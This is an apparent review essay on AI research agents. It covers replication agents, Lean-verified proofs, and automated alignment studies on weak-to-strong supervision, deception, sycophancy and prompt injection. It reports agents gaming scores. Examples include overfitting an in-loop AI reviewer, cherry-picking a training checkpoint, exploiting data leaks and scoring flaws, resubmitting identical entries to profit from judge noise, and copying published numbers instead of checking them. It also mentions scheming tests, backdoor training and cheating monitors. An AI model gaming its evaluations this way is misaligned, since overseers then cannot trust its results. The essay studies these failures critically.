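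None of the four checks addresses the bias that comes from picking the best result. ScientistTwo compares all of its successful ideas on the full benchmark and writes up the best. This is reasonable engineering, but it overestimates how good the winner is. If ten methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 points too high. Many of the gains are probably too large for this to explain, but it might matter for the four successful problems from one conference, where the median gain was 2.2%. Testing the chosen method once on data not used to choose it would settle the question.

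The reviewing loop has a similar weakness, and this time there is evidence of it. ScientistTwo revises each paper to satisfy an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. A second AI reviewer, hidden from the system, also scores the paper.

| Stage (49 papers) | Accepted by the reviewer in the loop | Accepted by the outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 47% | 49% |
| After one round of review | 80% | 73% |
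| After two rounds | 94% | 69% |

Both reviewers rated the papers higher after the first round, in which the system runs extra experiments to answer criticisms. After the second round, only the reviewer whose comments the system was answering rated them higher. The drop in the last column is two papers and could be chance, but the gain in the middle column clearly did not carry over to the other reviewer.

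Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system has not yet moved beyond "local algorithmic refinements". The set-up makes this likely, because every run starts from a published method and is meant to improve on it. A person has already decided that the problem is worth solving, so the novelty score can only affect which solution is chosen.

### Training an agent to replicate

Developers can also reward an agent for testing old claims. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks built from 100 well-known papers. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to rerun the experiment, usually in a smaller version, and produce the missing figure.

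There is no simple right answer to compare with, so the reward comes from an AI judge. One language model first writes a marking scheme, which the agent never sees. This model isn't shown the hidden figure, so that the scheme doesn't focus on details such as the range of an axis. A second model then has ten minutes to examine the agent's code, its full log and the original figure, and can rerun the code. It gives marks between 0 and 1 for five things: how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment really tests that claim, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent behaved honestly. The reward is the average mark across three separate judgements, which reduces noise.

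Falck and colleagues used this reward to train Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that directs a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex. Faraday outscored both Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of 68 tasks from scientific fields absent from its training. Its average score was 8% higher than that of Codex working alone and 6% higher than Claude's.

The differences in behaviour are more interesting than the scores. One task required training a small network to produce a regular pulse, and at first the training failed. Codex, working alone, steered the network towards the answer and then picked a point in training when the network happened to look right. Faraday's coding tool also tried a shortcut, setting the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly.

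Prompting did not produce the same improvement. The researchers had another model rewrite Codex's instructions 24 times using the judge's feedback. The final version described the faults correctly, but Codex's score barely improved. Instructions may therefore be enough to change which questions an agent asks, as with Fujimura's added sentence, but not how carefully it works.

On the tasks used to test it, the judge agreed with human experts on about 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The experts agreed with each other on about 65%. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, those on which the judge and a simpler version of it disagreed most. In a second test, they picked 41 attempts that the judge rated much better than both rivals', and people agreed in 29 cases, about twice as many as chance would give. Falck and colleagues rightly say that this does not show that people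 would prefer Faraday on average. The judge, the coding tool and one of the rivals all use GPT-5.5, so the judge may overlook the tool's typical faults.

Faraday's reward is a problem for anyone who wants to use Faraday to find out which papers are wrong, because two of the five marks depend on agreeing with the paper. An agent that carefully tested a false claim and failed to confirm it could score 0.6, with full marks for its experiment, its budget and its honesty, while an agent that somehow confirmed the claim could score 1. This does little harm when training on famous papers whose results mostly hold, but on the wider literature it would push the agent towards confirming whatever it reads. An obvious correction would be to add papers that are known to be wrong and reward the agent for failing to confirm them.

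### Mathematics, where a computer checks every step

All of these systems struggle because their checks can be wrong. When a mathematical proof is written in a language such as Lean, a program verifies that each step follows from the ones before. This brings the false positive rate almost to zero, so even surprising results are reliable. If hypotheses have a 1% chance of being true, and tests have a statistical power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 5%, only 14% of positive findings are true. With a false positive rate of one in a million, the share is above 99.9%. An agent can then pursue very unlikely results, and its failures use up only computing time.

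In November 2026 this produced two extraordinary results. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any referee to read, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it a day after its release.

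Four days later, OpenAI posted a preprint, with no named human authors, that settles how fast a computer can multiply large matrices (square tables of numbers). The computation required grows as the size of the table raised to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the power to be 2, as Maier notes in a separate article, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The result is a surprising answer to an old question, which is the kind of finding that most often fails to replicate in psychology.

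A proof checker verifies only the formal statement entered into it. Torres points out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers calculations without division, while the theorem in the paper allows division. The gap is probably easy to close, because Volker Strassen showed in the 1970s how to remove divisions from such calculations without adding much computation. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the claim, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

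Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Alpöge's proof, which also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, existed at first only as Lean code that nobody could follow. The mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman have proposed an open online project to simplify the proof, write a readable version and study its new mathematics. So far, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but have learned little from the proof about what to try next.

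People chose both problems long before the agents existed. Riemann stated his conjecture in 1859, and the matrix question dates from 1969, when Strassen found a faster method. Alpöge also guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, though Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians had already established that these questions mattered, so the agents needed hardly any research taste to pick them.

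Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their swarms of agents a scope but no scientific ideas, leaving the agents to choose their own theorems. Within weeks the swarms had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing everything properly would take them months. A proof checker could confirm the formal proofs much faster, but someone would still have to read the theorems to judge whether any were worth proving.

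## Choosing directions in automated alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to detect when the systems do not. Some of this work is close to routine engineering, such as training a chatbot to stop agreeing with users who are wrong. Other work concerns how a very capable model would behave in situations that nobody can safely set up. Most answers in alignment cannot be checked automatically, as a formal proof can, so an agent that chooses its own research directions could pursue a bad one for a long time before anybody noticed.

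### Questions without a quick test

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) calls a task crisp if people can verify success and experts agree on the answer, and fuzzy otherwise. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to explain how. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper includes among these the task of steering a body of research, which means deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

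Alignment researchers cannot test a model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the case they care about. Researchers who want a more capable model have more direct feedback, because they can train it, run a benchmark and adjust the training. In physics, later experiments tend to correct mistaken judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "ether", and the field gave up the idea after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Alignment researchers may not have that long to correct a mistake, because a developer could release a dangerous model based on a mistaken assessment.

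Combining evidence is another of these tasks. Suppose ten papers each test whether the same model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. A safe model always passes, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the initial chance of scheming is 50% and the tests are independent, ten passes reduce it to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, with a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and any model would pass. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is then about 9%. The papers are like checkers that share a fault, and in this field the mistake could do great harm.

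Bowkis and colleagues also expect training to make errors harder to find. If people reward agents for research that looks right, training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Nobody has measured how often this happens in alignment research, and the argument is mostly theoretical, but it is a good reason to start with problems whose results can be scored without human judgment.

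### Weak teachers and strong students

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, chose such a problem for a study published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model teaches a larger one. The small model stands in for people, and the larger one for a future AI system more capable than its supervisors. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents looked for ways to train the student that did not just copy the teacher's mistakes. Their score was

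performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

where the ceiling is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in model fees and computing. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans only adjusted existing methods and the agents could submit as often as they liked to the test that produced their final score.

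The agents' best method also did well on new kinds of task. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the study, it recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training system, and found no significant improvement. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 on the original task, so the best method may never have been tested at that scale.

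The agents' starting points seem to have mattered a lot. In the main run, each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. Another team of nine started without suggestions and soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. That team scored a little under three times the human baseline. Each condition had only one team, so luck may explain part of the difference.

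More detailed guidance did not help. The agents did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many of the ideas were similar and many that sounded principled did not work. A fixed workflow also held the agents back. Without one, they ran small experiments first and committed to full training only if the premise held.

Wen and colleagues conclude that an agent may not need research taste, in the sense of picking directions that turn out well, because it can try enough different directions to find the good ones. That is plausible when an agent costs $22 an hour and its results can be scored quickly. Trying many directions doesn't help with a question that has no score, and they accept that the bottleneck then moves from having ideas to designing evaluations.

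Even here, the agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some found accidental patterns in the data that gave away answers, and others exploited the scoring procedure. None of the researchers had predicted these attempts, and fixing the flaws led to new ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected such attempts. Some of the accidental patterns also appeared in test questions that were meant to be unfamiliar, so an ordinary test of generalisation would not have exposed them.

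### Ten failures with benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied the approach to ten known problems. They include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material that the model reads). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to invent ways of retraining a small open model. They shared a leaderboard, and each attempt could use about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Three to five benchmarks measured the failure, and for each one the evaluator calculated

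share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent cannot score well if it neglects any benchmark.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The retrained models also did better in almost every comparison in Petri, a behavioural audit in which another AI model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation.

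Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the other two benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 11.9%.

Chen and colleagues audited methods at different leaderboard ranks for two failures. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

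| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Better than about a tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Going from a low score to a middling one brought nearly all the benefit. Four methods per failure are too few to establish where improvement stops, but an agent that spends its second day raising a middling score to a top one may improve little else.

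### Whether human directions helped

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea, and the team then implemented the 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not see a result and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of them lucky. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. Because the score is a geometric mean, an idea that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero, and a person who saw that result might have fixed the idea in an afternoon.

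A fairer test started 30 runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own. The two groups did about equally well. In a test on jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards), giving each of a team's five agents a different human idea did not help either. These teams began with more varied methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a lot. The August test is stronger because it had seven teams in each condition instead of one. But its agents received detailed proposals, which had also done badly in April, when the suggestions that worked were vague. The August agents also began with a shared literature review, which may already have contained much of what the human ideas offered.

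For each failure, the agents mostly settled on one kind of method. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known paper. To counter this, Chen and colleagues added a novelty filter to two runs. An AI judge with web search rated how unlikely a researcher was to think of each method, and the agent could train only with methods that scored above 60 out of 100. This "surprise" score applied to the idea rather than the result, so it rewarded topic novelty.

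The filter produced less predictable methods, and they scored as well as or better than the usual ones on the benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no retraining. Two runs are too few to tell which outcome is typical, but both novel methods would have looked like successes on the benchmarks alone.

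### What the August scores leave out

The claim that these methods preserve general ability needs some qualification, because the check could reliably catch only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the model's instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also acknowledges that audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

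A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and none of these was a winner. Most were unchanged models that an agent had resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score. The rate is low, but it excludes any cheating the monitor could not detect.

In the study's most ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a larger and more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that model's alignment score on the audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is more encouraging than April's failed transfer to Sonnet 4, but this time the agent was optimising for the audit itself, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

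### Expert taste or shared fashion

Choosing between research proposals is harder to score than fixing a known failure. Anthropic's *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose by comparing their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each set, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

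The table shows how often researchers from the other pair agreed with a preference between proposals answering the same question. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only where raters felt sure of their judgement. It could help partly because many disagreements were avoidable. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements came from one person misreading the proposal, 6% from confusing text and 9% from not knowing about earlier work. Deeper disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems behave (about 23%) and different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count (21%).

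To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. The models' error bars extend about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models is unreliable.

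Fable 5 may be weak mainly at comparing proposals that answer the same question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which leaves only about 4 right out of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. On these same-question pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to dwell on this. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

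Discussion also helped the researchers' score on *TASTE*. A reader pointed out online that the researchers had talked over their judgements, while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

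None of this shows that the preferred proposals were better, because nobody carried them out. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, where people probably read the same papers and talk to one another. If everyone there overrates a technique, they will agree about it, and a model that makes the same mistake will score well. The filters may make this worse, since they keep the kind of judgement that other researchers tend to share. A strange but excellent proposal would probably divide the raters and be filtered out.

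*IdeaTaste* measures taste against later human publications, which also rewards following the crowd. Its finding that unusual AI ideas tend to be weaker rests on expert reviewers' opinions of ideas that nobody had tried. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* has agents work on the central question of an unpublished paper and asks the paper's authors to grade the work. These graders have at least seen how one approach turned out, but they may grade an agent harshly for choosing another.

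To distinguish taste from fashion, researchers would need to compare outcomes. They could carry out both proposals in a sample of pairs, as Si and colleagues did for single ideas, and see which produced more, though for the fuzziest questions they would have to agree on what counts as producing more. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished projects that are too recent to appear in their training data, which avoids part of this difficulty because the result is already known. Forecasts require fewer resources, and Kanke found that agents predicted the results of their own proposed experiments better than a base rate did. Reading and searching beforehand did not measurably improve those forecasts.

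### When the score misses the point

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, examines what happens inside such projects. Each run used four to six Claude agents, lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. A hidden test scored the submissions for a leaderboard.

In one run, the agents had to train a model with a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, that would survive further training. The test was so easy that they reached the maximum score almost at once. They then designed harder tests and found a method that worked, which made this the most successful of the three runs the team described. The team attributes this to the agents having no score left to improve, which freed them to pursue the purpose of the task.

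In the worst run, which was also the most open-ended, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions, and AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had noticed that the judges gave the same text very different scores, from 3.0 to 5.75 in one case, so they kept resubmitting it to get a high one. Asking them to try something new had little effect. The team notes that fixing the post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged this.

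In a third run, on teaching a model invented concepts, the researcher in charge thought everything had gone well. Later questioning of the agents revealed that one had made more than ten nearly identical submissions to benefit from noise in the score. This suggests that rising leaderboard scores are poor evidence that agents are still exploring.

Repeating a run did not produce new directions either. In the repeat of the backdoor run, the test again became too easy for the agents, who built harder ones and tried strategies equivalent to those in the first run. The team repeated the blog-post run with a different Claude model and more time, but both times the agents chose, unprompted, the share of a testing tool's code written by Claude as their main evidence. Three case studies cannot show how general this is, but they fit the narrowing that Chen and colleagues measured, and they suggest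 that starting the same project ten times is unlikely to produce ten different directions.

### Formulating the problem

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that carrying out research is no longer the main constraint. The note, written in March for a team that both does and funds alignment research, divides the work into four kinds:

- carrying out a specified experiment or proof
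- open-ended technical work within a known area
- turning a vague concern into a precise question
- deciding which questions matter

Africa expected agents to take over nearly all of the specified work within 6 to 12 months and to make good progress on open-ended technical work. Africa expected AI to help less with precise formulation, perhaps doubling people's productivity by serving as a brainstorming partner, with no larger change within 18 months. An agent can suggest twenty definitions of deception, but somebody has to see which of them captures what people are worried about. Three of the five research programmes Africa considered reported that they had not yet found the right precise questions.

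On this view, judgement becomes more valuable as experiments get cheaper, and funders should stop funding people who mainly implement other people's ideas. Africa admits that there is hardly any quantitative evidence on how well AI formulates problems, and that a good enough reasoner may be able to acquire taste by searching, in which case the forecast would fail quickly.

Human directions made no difference to the agents in the August study, but this is weak evidence against Africa's forecast because those directions concerned how to fix a failure that people had already defined. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark before admitting it, which is the work Africa considers scarce. Arcadia Impact's backdoor run is better evidence against the forecast, because the agents there recognised that their test was inadequate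 and built better ones. However, it is only one case, and people had still chosen the subject.

Developers reasonably answer that measurable problems are worth solving even if they are not the deepest ones. Sycophancy and prompt injection affect people now. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Wen and colleagues add that handing well-specified problems to agents should free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. Better weak-to-strong methods might also help to train agents for work that nobody can score directly. The argument is sound as long as people spend the time they gain on the vaguer problems, but an organisation that measures its progress by benchmarks may be tempted to give them more benchmarks instead.

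### Scorable questions and original ones

An operator who gave computing time to whichever project showed the most measurable progress would keep funding work on failures that already have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues recognise this danger. Their agents have no score to improve on new or rare failures, which lack benchmarks, and failures that appear only after days of work give feedback too slowly for the agents to make hundreds of attempts.

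A preference for scores can also distort work on a problem that does have a benchmark. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that closed most of the gap partly worked by making the model refuse harmless requests. A separate check rejected methods for doing this. The rejected methods had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones.

Rewarding originality instead would bring the opposite danger. In the August study, the novelty filter only decided which methods the agents could try, and benchmarks and an audit then tested them. Without those tests, the novel sycophancy method would still have counted as original, with no evidence against it. Every proposal is in that position when a question has no test. Bowkis and colleagues expect some future alignment arguments to use concepts that people cannot follow, and Arcadia Impact already finds that its agents' descriptions of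 their work become incomprehensible as a run goes on. Reviewers may easily mistake an argument they cannot follow for an original one.

Anyone can detect fairly easily that agents are neglecting questions that can't be scored, by comparing the agents' topics with a list of the failures people worry about. An original but mistaken argument is harder to detect, because that takes people who can judge the argument. The researchers in TASTE agreed about as often as expected by chance until they discussed the proposals and set aside the judgements they were unsure of.

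## Proposals for what research agents should prefer

Operators worried about both neglected questions and claims that are original but wrong still have to tell agents what to prefer. Researchers have proposed that agents look for surprises, that they check existing claims, that people choose the agents' questions, and that agents hold a mix of projects weighted by value, chance of success and cost.

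### Looking for what models fail to predict

The sociologist James Evans has made the fullest case for surprise. Evans, Petroff and King (2026), in *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, start from information theory, in which a message the receiver fully expected carries no information. They imagine two graduate students with the same experiments and results. One writes for the subfield that expected the findings, and the other for an equally relevant audience that did not. Evans and his coauthors consider the second dissertation more valuable because more people learn from it.

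Language models could make this practical, because a model trained on a field's papers roughly captures what the field expects. University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* proposes inverting such models to find what they fail to predict, as a remedy for the narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured. In a similar earlier effort, Evans's team tuned a model that predicted discoveries to "avoid the crowd", according to Axios' *AI is speeding up scientific discoveries and helping to spot new ideas* (2023). The model then generated "alien" hypotheses, which looked plausible but were unlikely to occur to scientists soon.

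Much of the evidence that surprise is rewarded concerns surprising topics, although the argument is about surprising results. Evans and colleagues cite analyses in which papers with the most surprising combinations of content and field were about five times as likely to become massive hits, as measured by citations. These analyses measure the novelty of topics, so they leave open whether unexpected findings are true.

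One proposal links surprise with truth by drawing on a 2017 study of crowds. Most people wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If people also predict how others will answer, the answer that is more popular than predicted tends to be right, because those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people don't. This method relies on some respondents knowing something the others don't, and agents that share a model and a dataset have little such private knowledge to pool.

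Evans and colleagues raise a serious objection themselves, which they call "reverse-HARKing". In HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, a researcher presents a surprising result as one they expected. Reverse-HARKing means choosing a finding because it surprises somebody, and choosing an audience because it is easily surprised. An agent could do this mechanically by comparing one result with the expectations of fifty fields and writing for the field whose expectations were furthest from the result.

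Their answer is that the more surprising an author makes a finding sound, the stronger and more varied the evidence should be. That norm would be hard to object to, but it changes the proposal. An operator who followed it would reward a surprising finding only after independent checks had confirmed it, so the agents would spend much of their effort on checking.

### Which human traits to copy

Surprise is one of several traits that developers might copy from good scientists. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, also consider curiosity, interest, creativity and understanding, and want definitions that fit people and machines equally well. The computable definitions proposed so far all leave something out. For example, Bayesian surprise measures a change of belief but does not capture the sense of elegance that scientists often report when an unexpected result makes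 sense.

Psychologists describe things as interesting when they are new and complex but still seem comprehensible. Krenn's group had more than 100 research group leaders rate how interesting they found over 4,000 AI-generated ideas, but Krenn and Champion still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Attempts to automate creativity, usually defined as novelty plus usefulness, have been more successful in cooking. IBM's Chef Watson scored recipes by how far they departed from known dishes and how pleasant their flavours were likely to be, and chefs judged many of the results both new and good. However, Chef Watson used flavour data, and most sciences have no equivalent.

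Understanding may be the trait most worth copying. Krenn and Champion use the philosopher Henk de Regt's definition, that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can see what a theory of it implies without doing the exact calculation. Krenn's group used this idea to build Theseus, a program that designs quantum-optics experiments as simplified graphs, so that people can usually see why a design works and reuse the principle. Another of the group's programs designed more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than existing designs. After half a year of analysis, the researchers could confirm the calculations but not explain why the designs worked.

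An agent that preferred understandable results would give people more to build on, but it might also discard hard-to-understand results such as the detectors. Krenn and Champion also ask whether machines would benefit from rivalry or an artificial version of mortality. Rivalry seems a poor choice because the priority rule, which rewards scientists for being first, already discourages them from checking results.

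### Checking what others have claimed

People earn little credit for checking research, and agents are good at the simplest form of it, reproducing a paper's results from its original data and code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on 221 such tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex got 62.1% of the tasks right, and every task right for 35.8% of the papers. Both agents ran on models that are now several generations old.

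These figures measure how well the agents reproduce results, not how reproducible the literature is. Apart from ten tasks with missing data or code, the benchmark contains only results that came out the same in three manual runs. It also tests reproduction rather than replication. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) was built because no earlier benchmark tested agents that must first find a new sample.

A checker that knows the expected answer may repeat it. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the original paper to the files, both agents reproduced slightly more results. But on the ten tasks where the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3% and Codex's from 100% to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the published number. Subtle changes in the prompt could also push them to search for an analysis that confirmed the paper. Ten tasks is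 a small sample, but confirming a result that can't be reproduced is the worst mistake a checker can make. Operators can prevent some of these mistakes by hiding the published results until the agent has finished.

Choosing what to check is harder. Lewandowsky and Oberauer's simulation suggested that replicating everything wastes effort when most findings interest nobody, so an agent that checks claims still needs to judge which ones matter. A preference for checking also doesn't help anyone decide what new claims to produce.

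### Leaving the questions to people

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi doubts that machines should decide what is worth pursuing, and argues that systems that predict discoveries or recommend research ideas also steer the science they predict. If a model forecasts that researchers will soon combine two ideas, and some of them read the forecast and start work on the combination, the forecast comes true partly because the model made it. Before anyone uses such a system, its accuracy shows that it has learned something about how science develops, but once researchers use it, its accuracy may only show how much it influences them.

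Khosrowi distinguishes five ways a system can influence research: it can speed up work that people would have done anyway, open up worthwhile work they would have missed, draw them into worthless projects, close off good ones, or keep them out of bad ones. To tell which has happened, an evaluator would need to know what researchers would have done without the system.

Khosrowi also warns of a "naturalistic fallacy trap", in which developers conclude that a line of research is good because it is likely to be pursued. Published papers reflect funding, fashion and personal connections as well as merit, and a model trained to predict them learns all of these influences. The warning applies equally to Evans's approach, since a discovery is not worth making merely because nobody would otherwise make it. Someone has to judge whether a disease or a security risk deserves attention, and that judgement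 depends on social and moral values.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, reach a similar position on practical grounds. They accept that agents can work autonomously in mathematics, but argue that in the natural sciences they should remain "co-scientists". Their main worry about problem selection is the McNamara fallacy, which is measuring what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant. In research on solid battery electrolytes, an agent can search for materials that conduct ions well, but people decide before the search begins whether conductivity, rather than manufacturing or stability, is what holds the field back. Bisht and colleagues see this as a flaw in present designs, and hope that future agents will learn from public peer reviews how to choose problems.

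Khosrowi thinks a compromise in which people set the values and agents do the searching would be hard to maintain. Researchers often discover what they value while they work, as happened with fairness in machine learning. Recommendations can carry hidden values, institutions would struggle to make hurried researchers stop and reflect, and most existing systems give users no way to state their values.

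A different objection, which seems stronger to anyone who wants agents to explore, is that people choose conservatively. Evaluators mark down unusual proposals, and scientists prefer ideas that resemble their own. Khosrowi answers the general point that humans are biased too by noting that automation spreads the same bias much more widely. That is true as long as many different people set the questions. If a few employees of one company write the briefs for a million agents, human direction could be as uniform as automated direction.

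One experiment gives some idea of what a person's preferences contribute. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had agents study how a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through obstacles. They ran the same research loop twice, across eleven lines of research. In one run, the agents consulted kkanbu, a program that answers questions from a stored record of one researcher's tastes, while in the other the agents decided for themselves.

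The agents with kkanbu explored more widely. Five of their experiments adjusted the robot's behaviour after training, which none of the other run's 34 experiments did. They also carried lessons from one line of research to another, while the agents without kkanbu worked out the same diagnosis separately in seven lines. But the run without kkanbu produced the best newly trained robot, with a weighted success rate of about 91%, compared with 88% for the best in the kkanbu run. An already trained robot with an added filter reached 92% in the kkanbu run, but the researchers had used the test itself to choose the filter's setting from five options. A different person operated each run, so even the difference in what the agents explored may not be entirely due to kkanbu.

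### Weighing value, odds and cost

The remaining proposal is to treat research as a portfolio. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, who helped to build Adam, argues that an agent should assign a probability to each hypothesis and prefer experiments that distinguish between competing hypotheses. Amayuelas and colleagues also recommend such experiments. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* adds cost, risk and an organisation's mission to the calculation. A rare but disastrous event may deserve study even if the expected gain in information is small.

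The numbers in the following example are invented. Each study has a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05. A safe hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, and a true finding is worth 1. A risky hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.05, and a true finding is worth 15. Each published false claim is worth -10. The agent can publish its positive results immediately or publish only those that replicate in a second, independent study.

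When risky hypotheses are checked, each study yields an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032 true findings that survive the check. At 15 each, these are worth 0.48. Each study also yields about 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0024 false findings that survive, which subtract 0.024 at 10 each. The net value is 0.456. Only positive results need a check, and each study produces an average of 0.04 + 0.0475 = 0.0875 of them. If a check takes the same resources as a study, each study and its checks use 1.0875 units of resources, and the value per unit is 0.456 / 1.0875 = 0.42.

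| Policy | Gain from true claims | Loss from false claims | Value per unit of cost, check costs 1 study | Value per unit of cost, check costs 30 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
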